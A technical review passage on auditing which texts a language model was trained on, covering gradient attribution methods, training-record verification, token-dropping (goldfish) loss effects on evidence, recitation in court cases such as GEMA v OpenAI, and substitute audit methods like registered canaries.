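The most direct way to measure a text's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that this is impractical because it requires a separate retraining for each text, the result depends heavily on random variation between training runs, and it can miss the effects of groups of texts. For example, if an article appears 50 times, removing one copy may change almost nothing even if removing all 50 would change a lot. Deduplication should make this measure more informative, because the remaining copy accounts for all of the article's influence.

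Gradients give a cheaper estimate. A training step on a text z changes the weights by −η g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on an output z′ by η g(z) · g(z′). The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so it is large when both texts push the same weights in the same direction. TracIn, a method that *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes, sums this quantity over checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training):

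score(z, z′) = Σ_t η_t × g_t(z) · g_t(z′)

Here t numbers the checkpoints. A positive score means that training on z probably made the output more likely.

The gradient of a text is the average of the gradients for predicting each of its tokens, and a token-dropping loss leaves the dropped tokens out of that average. Suppose a training text contains "The bridge opened in 1931", and a model later gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened. The table shows invented dot products between the gradient for each predicted token and the gradient of the model's answer.

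| Token to predict | Dot product | Counts in the goldfish loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bridge | 0.2 | Yes |
| opened | 0.4 | Yes |
| in | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1931 | 7.2 | No |

The average is 8.0/4 = 2.0 with the ordinary loss and 0.8/3, or about 0.27, with the goldfish loss. The date can still affect the gradient through the words that follow it. A tool that assumes the ordinary loss would overstate the text's influence by a factor of 7.5, and might identify the text as the source of the date when the model had learned it elsewhere.

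Anyone who knows the mask can easily correct for this by leaving the dropped tokens out of g(z). The auditor should still compute g(z′) from every token of the model's answer, because the aim is to find what made the whole answer likely. Attribution tools often use masks already. Fine-tuning usually trains a model only on the answers in its examples, so *Form Over Content* takes gradients only from the answers.

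The error should be small for most long texts because the average over the kept tokens is usually close to the average over all tokens. It matters most when an answer depends on one or two tokens, such as a date or a name.

A tool that runs during training can avoid the problem. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) scores each text by how much its gradient differs from the others in its batch. A text whose gradient stands out can leave more information about itself in the model, and the score strongly predicted which sequences an attacker could extract. If the tool uses the same gradients as the training run, it automatically accounts for the mask. This follows from the method's definition, as do the effects of a mask on TracIn.

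### Attribution on large models

The plain dot product is a weak measure even without a mask. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared it with influence functions, which also correct for directions that many training gradients share. On GPT-2 small, they checked each method's predictions against models retrained on parts of the data. The average rank correlation was 0.06 for the dot product, 0.31 for LoGRA (an earlier influence-function method) and 0.34 for their own method, LoRIF.

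Retraining larger models repeatedly would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used a "tail-patch" test. They trained the model for one more step on the texts that a tracing method had ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the output rose.

| Method | OLMo 3 7B | Apertus 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.144% | not reported |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.411% | not reported |
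| LoGRA | 0.546% | 0.177% |
| LoRIF | 0.986% | 0.391% |

LoRIF was clearly better than LoGRA on both models. But when a language model rated the relevance of LoRIF's top result for each Apertus answer, the average was only 2.91 out of 5, so many of the results would be of limited use to an auditor.

The Apertus models were pretrained with the goldfish loss, but this study doesn't show how the loss's mask affects attribution because it covers only fine-tuning data, up to 3.8 million examples. The compressed gradients for Apertus took up 1,335 GiB. At the same size per text, OLMo's 3.2 billion training documents would need about 1.2 petabytes. Li and colleagues leave tests at full pretraining scale to future work.

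The tail-patch test could also mislead an auditor of a goldfish model. If the extra training step used the ordinary loss, training on the bridge sentence would raise the probability of "1931", and the test would appear to confirm the wrong attribution. To avoid this, the auditor has to apply the developer's mask in the extra step.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) came closer to full pretraining by tracing the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model to C4, a large collection of web pages. Its gradient method, TrackStar, did better than earlier ones, but BM25, a keyword search method, was still better at finding texts that state the fact in question. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), other benchmarks give conflicting results on whether keyword search or gradients work better, and they differ in too many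 ways to show why.

Some developers don't attempt gradient-based attribution at this scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the necessary calculation intractable for its models. It instead retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to the output's, and describes this as a proxy for influence. Similarity search and keyword search don't use the training loss, so a mask doesn't distort their scores. But for the answer "1931", they would still return the bridge sentence, even though the model had never learned to predict the date from it.

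### Checking the training record

All of these tools depend on the auditor having the right data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a protocol to check this. The developer gives a verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings (including the loss function), and a series of checkpoints. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, so changing one character of the data would change both. This makes it very hard to invent a different dataset that leads to the same final model.

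The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original. The protocol instead repeats a few segments between checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the declared ones. It checks the rest with a much cheaper memorization score. For a text d and a checkpoint W,

M(d, W) = (average loss on validation texts) − (loss on d)

The validation texts are held back from training. If their average loss is 3.0 and the loss on d is 2.9, the score is 0.1. A model fits the data it has just seen slightly too closely, so the average score for a segment's texts should peak at the checkpoint right after that segment and then fade. If the developer made up the checkpoints, the peaks will be missing or in the wrong places.

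Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. A 1% sample of the data was usually enough to detect it. They estimate that the new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as training. The peaks were clearer in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model, they were hard to detect near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

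The Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, and the GPT-2 run made just under one pass through its corpus, so the signal doesn't depend on heavy repetition. A text that appears once is very hard to detect in a finished model, but the verifier here measures loss soon after the model trains on each text and averages over thousands of them. An ordinary auditor can't do either without the intermediate checkpoints.

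### The test for skipped data

A developer might claim to have trained on data that it skipped, for example to hide that it used something else. To detect this, the verifier computes how much each text's score rose between the checkpoints before and after its segment. The verifier then sets a mark that, say, 10% of validation texts fall below, and computes

λ = (share of the segment's texts below the mark) / (share of validation texts below the mark)

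Skipped texts should behave like validation texts. If the developer skipped 30% of a segment, λ should be at least 0.3, so a low λ limits how much the developer could have skipped. In the GPT-2 experiments, the test distinguished honest segments from those with as little as 5% of the data missing. For the smallest Pythia model, the limit was too loose to be useful. A high λ doesn't prove cheating, so the verifier would repeat the segment's training to check.

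As with membership scores, a token-dropping loss would weaken the signal by a fraction 1/k. The peak would come at the same checkpoint but be 25% lower at k = 4 and 2% lower at k = 50, so more texts from an honestly reported segment would fall below the threshold.

The table shows how much this could matter, assuming ordinary training raises the average score by one standard deviation of the score changes among validation texts, the changes follow bell curves of equal width, and the noise is independent across tokens.

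| Loss used in training | Tokens the verifier scores | Signal relative to ordinary training | λ for an honest segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | All | 100% | 0.11 |
| Goldfish, k = 50 | All | 98% | 0.12 |
| Goldfish, k = 4 | All | 75% | 0.21 |
| Goldfish, k = 4 | Kept tokens only | 87% | 0.16 |

A verifier who didn't know about the mask might suspect an honest developer of skipping up to a fifth of the data. But the verifier here has the training code, so they can run the masking function and score only the kept tokens in both the training and validation texts. This restores the full average rise. The signal is still weaker than after ordinary training because each text has fewer tokens to average over.

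Repeating a training segment should work normally if the verifier uses the declared loss, including the mask. If the developer had secretly used a different loss, the repeated segment would produce different weights. Choi and colleagues could detect the addition of 5% more data from GitHub this way, so an undeclared mask that drops a quarter of the tokens would probably be detectable too. It is less clear whether a mask with k = 50 would be.

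A verifier could also use the gap between the losses on dropped and kept tokens to check whether a developer used the goldfish loss it declared. One GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so a 1% sample would include roughly 98,000 dropped tokens at k = 50. If token losses have a standard deviation of 3, chance would typically move the gap by only about 0.01, so the verifier could detect even a very small gap. Choi and colleagues did not test this or any other effect of a mask, but these effects all follow from the definition of the score.

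### A mistake in a published record

A training record can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found an apparent example while developing a test for whether one model derives from another. They ranked a model's training texts by the probability the model gave them and compared this ranking with the order in which the model trained on them. Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in their training. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no such pattern except by chance.

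The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they were highly statistically significant because the tests used up to a million text samples. One model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, didn't fit the order of the deduplicated data. The test gave strong evidence (p = 10^−60) that it had trained on the ordinary Pile, contrary to its name and documentation. Any study that used this model to measure the effects of deduplication may have compared two models trained on the same data.

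Token dropping should have little effect on this test. If it weakens the correlation by a fraction 1/k, the verifier can compensate by using about 1.8 times as many texts at k = 4, or 4% more at k = 50. No one seems to have measured the effect.

### Texts the developer doesn't declare

The 2023 protocol is sensitive to masks, but its bigger weakness is that the verifier can't compute a memorization score for a text that the developer leaves out of the record. Repeating a segment can reveal extra data, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol doesn't work when the data isn't fully known in advance, as in reinforcement learning, and that it requires developers to disclose confidential data,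 weights and code.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, confirmed that the statistical test doesn't reliably detect added data. Their alternative is a tamper-evident log that software writes during training. For each update, the log records a fingerprint of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. The software also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data and training program produce the recorded weights. Replaying 1% of updates detected additions, removals and substitutions almost every time once they were large enough to poison a model. The largest test model had 2 billion parameters, and the log made its training at most 19% slower.

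A mask shouldn't affect these checks, because the replayed program includes the loss. But a 1% sample gives weak protection to a single author. Suppose a developer secretly adds a novel of 100,000 tokens, split into 25 sequences that fall in 25 different updates. The chance that the software replays at least one of those updates is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%. If the developer adds 20 such novels in 500 different updates, the chance is over 99%. The method also assumes the developer can't tamper with the logging software, which runs on the developer's own machines.

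Cryptography could remove the need for that assumption. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning. The developer commits to a dataset, then proves for each step that the batch came from it and that the loss and gradients followed the declared program. If the program includes a mask, the proof covers it too. Liu and Sharma consider most proofs of this kind too slow for large training runs. They cite one system that needs just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

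*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that needs less computation, and the amount needed doesn't grow with the number of training steps. The proof certifies only that a model reaches a claimed value of the training objective on texts the auditor chooses. For a goldfish model, the developer would have to specify whether that objective includes the mask, because the values with and without the mask can differ a lot.

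## What silence proves, and what can replace recitation

Few outsiders can check a model's training records. Most can only give the model the opening of a text and see whether it continues word for word. What they can conclude depends on how often a model trained on the text recites it, and how often a model that wasn't would produce the same words anyway. Suppression makes models less likely to recite text they trained on, so a failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the text wasn't in the training data.

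### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An auditor thinks a developer is as likely to have trained on a certain novel as not. A model trained on the novel recites a test passage 50% of the time, and a model that wasn't produces it 1% of the time.

In 200 such audits, 100 models were trained on the novel and 100 were not. Of the 51 models that recite the passage, 50 were trained on the novel, so recitation raises the probability that a model was trained on it from 50% to 98%. The other 149 models do not recite the passage, but 50 of them were also trained on the novel, so silence lowers the probability to 34%.

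If suppression cuts the recitation rate among models trained on the novel to 2%, then 98 of the 197 silent models trained on it, so the probability that a silent model trained on the novel is still about 50%. Only three models recite, and two of them trained on the novel, so reciting raises the probability to 67%. The last row of the table is for an auditor who thinks the developer is as likely to have suppressed recall as not.

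| Did the developer suppress recall? | Probability of use after a recital | Probability of use after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 98% | 34% |
| Yes | 67% | 50% |
| Unknown | 96% | 43% |

The 67% figure assumes that suppression doesn't affect false recitals. Some of these come from near-copies elsewhere in the data, and suppression would reduce those too. If it cut the 1% false-recital rate in the same proportion, to 0.04%, a recital would again mean a 98% probability of use. Silence would still leave the probability at about 50%, so the conclusion that suppression makes silence uninformative is firmer than the 67% figure.

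Even without suppression, a model's failure to recite a single passage is weak evidence that it never saw that passage in training. OLMo 2 32B completed 0.74% of the 50-token Wikipedia endings it had seen and 0.04% of those it had not. At those rates, one failure lowers a 50% probability that the model saw the passage to only 49.8%. If passages were independent, 500 failures in a row would lower the probability that it had seen them to about 3%. But Llama 3.1 70B memorized some books far better than others, so 500 failures on one novel are much weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

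### Reciting a passage that is not in the data

A model can also recite a passage that its developer removed from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted these 50-token passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

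With only exact copies deleted, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. They still completed about 1% after the strictest filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with one of the passages.

The researchers took a random sample of the passages that the models could still complete after deletion and found near-copies of each one in the original data, so the models had not recreated the text independently. With stricter filters, more of the remaining passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although it had never seen any of them verbatim.

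These percentages bear on whether a model that recites a passage would have done so without one particular copy. For short passages, it often would have. The percentages are not false positive rates for an arbitrary novel, because the first study included only passages that a model had already completed. As with near-copies in membership tests, recitation without a particular copy matters little to a novelist but a lot to a website owner who wants to prove that a developer copied a page from their site.

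Someone who controls the training data can also deliberately make a model recite a text. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. After fine-tuning on these versions, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models could complete the originals word for word, in some cases after only a few training steps. Recitation is therefore good evidence that a text's content reached the model, but an ordinary search of the training files may not find the text.

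### Recital in court

The most important ruling on recitation so far came in November 2025, when the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had turned web search off and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing a work with a model's answer to a simple prompt can be enough to convince a court that the model has memorized it. PwC's case summary, *LG München*, adds that the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.

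The court did not require ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics exactly. OpenAI objected that nearly all the answers were "hallucinations" rather than faithful copies, and the court confirmed that ChatGPT had changed the lyrics. A court that accepts altered text might also accept the output of a model trained with the goldfish loss, if it stays close enough to the original. The goldfish loss also works worst on texts like popular lyrics, which appear on many websites with different line breaks.

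The case is a limited precedent for proving use. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, writes that the comparison convinced the court even without knowledge of the specific training data, but the judgment also records as a fact that the lyrics were in that data. GEMA needed the recital to prove that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics.

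The recitation did give GEMA access to information it couldn't have obtained alone. The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to disclose how extensively it had reproduced the lyrics and how much money it had made from them. The ruling is not final, and Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The same regional court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court considered the model a copy of the songs because people can get the originals out of it, and that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The orders in LG München I (2026) also forbid Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a model. A claim about copying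 for training doesn't depend on what the finished model can reproduce, so a songwriter could bring one over a model that never recites. The songwriter would still need some other way to prove that the developer had used the song.

In two American cases from 2025, nobody needed a model to recite books to prove that a company had used them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge et al., 2026) points out that the decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta did not deny having trained on the plaintiffs' books. The judge noted that even prompts designed to extract training text got no more than about 50 words of any of those books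 from Llama. This limited recitation helped Meta argue that the model did not substitute for the books, but it would have been a poor guide to whether Meta had used them.

### Rules that remove the evidence

A developer who loses a case like GEMA's has to prevent further infringing output. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court placed this duty on providers even though training data is hard to remove from a finished model. The law firm suggests that developers may need output filters, licences or retraining. Developers who sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training texts.

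These rules are reasonable, since a chatbot that reproduces novels for free harms their authors. But every developer that complies also removes evidence that outsiders rely on. The extreme case is an output filter, which can block every recitation while the model's weights still contain the whole text. In the worked example, the first rate would fall to zero, and silence would give no evidence about whether the text was used in training.

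The EU's AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, developers must name the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual works. A novelist might learn from the summary that a developer had scraped a site known for pirated books, but not whether a particular novel was among the files used in training.

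### Is suppression worth the loss?

The first argument for suppression is that it protects the people whose details are in the training data, but keeping a model from reciting those details solves only part of the privacy problem. Mireshghallah and Li count regurgitated training data as one of five kinds of privacy incident, yet 92% of the 1,322 privacy papers they reviewed dealt with either memorization or cryptographic protection of chats. Still, suppression is an effective remedy for regurgitation and takes few resources. It also reduces copied output.

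Defenders of suppression can also argue that it does little harm to audits. Ertan and colleagues describe membership tests on pretraining data as largely ineffective, because a model typically sees each text only once. Models also rarely recite such texts, even when trained with the ordinary loss. For a little-known novel that appears once in a corpus, the goldfish loss therefore removes evidence that an audit would rarely have found anyway.

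Recitation used to work as a test for texts that appeared many times in the training data, and it was often the only test that worked for people without special access. Hans and colleagues found that membership tests still work on heavily repeated texts after goldfish training, but these tests need token probabilities. Auditors who have those probabilities lose some accuracy, but auditors who see only the model's text may have no working test left.

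On balance, the privacy argument is stronger, because nobody can take back a leaked password, whereas evidence about training data can come from other sources. But the developer controls most of those sources, so suppression is much easier to defend when the developer also gives auditors other evidence to replace recitation.

### Looking at the data

The simplest substitute for recitation is to let an auditor search the training files. This search works equally well for texts the model never recites. The outcomes of the American cases also suggest that courts are comfortable with records as evidence. However, the auditor has to trust that the files are complete and are the ones the developer used. A training-record protocol can check part of this, though it has trouble detecting small undeclared additions.

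The search should also count near-copies as matches. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI looked for shared stretches of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's training data for test questions, while Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Such searches can miss Liu and colleagues' scrambled texts, as well as copies with accidental errors, such as those from scanning. Access to the data can stay confidential if a neutral expert runs the search and reports the matches to the rights holder.

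### An unsuppressed version of the model

A developer could instead give auditors confidential access to a version of the model without suppression. The most obvious choice is a checkpoint from before unlearning, when the model could still recite the text. An earlier checkpoint would also work if the developer used the goldfish loss only late in training. If the developer used it from the start, no such checkpoint exists, and training a second model without it would cost about as much as training the original.

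Memorization sinks would avoid the second training run, because the developer could switch the sink neurons back on for the auditor. This is speculative, since Ghosal and colleagues built the sinks to remove memorized text and nobody appears to have tried them as an audit tool.

Either version would contain the private text suppression is supposed to protect. The auditor should therefore work on the developer's machines or in a secure facility, and take away only results, such as the number of passages the model completed. The auditor also needs proof that the checkpoint came from the same training run. Otherwise, a developer could supply a different model that was never trained on the disputed books.

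### Disclosing the mask

A developer that uses the goldfish loss could disclose its mask key with almost no effort. The key consists of the hash function, the values of k and h, the tokenizer and any text clean-up. An auditor with the key and token probabilities could then compare the loss on dropped and kept tokens in a suspect text.

It would also require unusually little trust, because the auditor could first try the key on texts the developer admits using, such as popular Wikipedia articles. The dropped tokens should have a higher loss than the kept ones if the key is real, and the same loss if it is false. No one seems to have tested this on a trained model.

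But the key would also help people who want to extract text. An attacker who knows where the gaps are can try the likely words at each gap and keep the one after which the model becomes confident again. If a passage has 12 gaps and the right word is always among the ten most likely, this takes at most about 120 guesses, compared with a trillion to try every combination. Giving the key only to approved auditors would be safer than publishing it, at least for models trained on private text.

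### Canaries registered before training

Canaries can give an auditor a test with a known error rate if someone independent chooses them at random and records the choice before training. A registry could create 1,000 pairs of similar strings and toss a coin for each pair to decide which string to plant. It would then publish a hash (a fingerprint) of the list so that nobody could secretly change it later. After training, the auditor would check which string in each pair had the lower loss.

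The planted strings should win about 500 of the 1,000 comparisons if the developer didn't use them. In the CroissantLLM experiment, 100-token traps inserted once had an AUC of 0.550, and at that rate the planted strings would win about 550. Chance alone would produce that many wins in fewer than one audit in 1,000, even though each string is almost undetectable on its own.

The result depends on who plants the strings. If data owners hide them in their own pages, a positive result is evidence that the developer used those pages. A developer that gets the list of strings can filter them out, so the registry has to keep the list secret until after training.

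If the developer knowingly plants the registry's strings, they can't show whether anyone's novel was in the data, but they can show how much the model retains. The registry could plant strings in 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies and publish how often the model recites each kind. Outsiders could then estimate the first rate in the worked example and judge how much weight to give a failure to recite. The Apertus team did something close to this with its Gutenberg passages. Its results imply that an Apertus model's failure to recite a book is almost no evidence about whether the book was in the data. But the team ran that test on its own models, and no independent registry of this kind seems to exist.

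Planting canaries shouldn't noticeably hurt a model. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, including one with several types of canary. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data and had minimal effect on the model's performance.

One of the ten was a different kind of marker, random noise that the researchers added to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) of some training texts. They later checked whether the model's gradients on those texts lined up with the noise. At a 1% false positive rate, the test consistently did better than chance, and it worked best for texts from late in training. The developer has to add the noise and the auditor needs the weights, so the test is better suited to audits with a cooperative developer than to disputes.

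### Testing a whole collection

A publisher with hundreds of papers can ask whether a developer used the collection without having to prove it for each paper. Niu and colleagues designed such a test in their framework for training data audits. It has four steps:

1. Split each document into chunks and give each chunk a membership score. The score combines perplexity, Min-K% and similar measures, with weights learned from a few documents whose status the auditor already knows.
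2. Compare each chunk with chunks from documents that the model never saw. If n unseen chunks are available and c of them score at least as high, the chunk's p-value is (1 + c)/(n + 1).
3. Combine the chunks into a document score, the average of cot(πp).
4. Compare the document scores in the collection with those of other unseen documents.

The cotangent in step 3 keeps a strong signal in one passage from disappearing in the average. Suppose a paper has eight chunks, one with p = 0.001 and the rest with p = 0.5. The first chunk contributes cot(0.001π), or about 318, and the others contribute zero, so the paper scores about 40. A plain average of 1 − p would be 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

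For step 4, the researchers rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and compute

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between the groups) − (average distance within the collection) − (average distance within the unseen group)

They then shuffle the documents between the two groups many times. If few shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, the collection differs from unseen text by more than chance would explain.

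Niu and colleagues tried the test on Pythia-6.9B, a model whose training papers are public, using collections of scientific papers. Half of the papers in each collection were in the model's training data. The test detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and 100% of collections of 100.

The method did much worse at naming the individual papers in the training data. To limit false positives, the researchers sorted the p-values of all m papers and found the largest rank r at which the r-th smallest p-value was no more than 0.10 × r/m. They named every paper up to that rank. On average, no more than 10% of the named papers should be ones that were not in the training data. To name ten papers out of 100, the auditor needs ten p-values of 0.01 or less. When half of each collection was in the training data, the method named fewer than 10% of the papers that had been used, and even when every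 paper had been used, it named only 11% to 13%. A publisher could therefore be almost certain that a developer had used its journals and still be unable to tell which articles were used.

This error control works only if the unseen documents are comparable, because the test reacts to any difference between the two groups, including topic, date or length. Niu and colleagues suggest using texts published after a model's release as the unseen group. Such texts are easy to find, but they reintroduce a difference in date. In an experiment with medical questions and answers, a comparison group with too many long answers pushed the share of false accusations above 10% in one setting. The Pythia results avoid most of these problems because the Pile includes held-out papers, but an outside auditor of a commercial model won't have such a set.

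Nobody seems to have run the test on a model trained with a token-dropping loss. An auditor could probably make up for the weaker signal by using more documents, which is manageable for a large publisher but not for someone with one novel. Ertan and colleagues found that membership evidence in general also weakens when the training text has been reworded.

### Comparing the substitutes

| Substitute | Access needed | What the auditor has to trust | Tested? |
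| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data inspection | Training files, directly or through an expert | The files are complete and are the ones used | Yes, though checks on the files miss small additions |
| Unsuppressed checkpoint | Confidential queries to a second model | The checkpoint is from the same run | Not as a formal audit |
| Memorization sinks | Confidential queries with the sinks on | The developer hasn't changed the sinks | Not as an audit tool |
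| Mask key | Token probabilities and the key | Very little, since known training texts expose a false key | No |
| Registered canaries | Usually token probabilities | The list stayed secret until after training | Canaries yes, an independent registry no |
| Collection-level test | Token probabilities and comparable unseen texts | The unseen texts are truly comparable | Yes, but not with token dropping |

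Data inspection is the best of these wherever a court or regulator can order it, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned. Elsewhere, registered canaries look most promising, because their error rate comes from a random choice rather than a guess about which texts are comparable. But they can't help with models already trained or books published without them.

Someone who can only read a chatbot's replies can't use most of these options. The main exception is a made-up fact planted as a canary, which an owner can check for by asking the chatbot a question. However, a single publisher might not be able to plant the fact in enough documents for the model to learn it.
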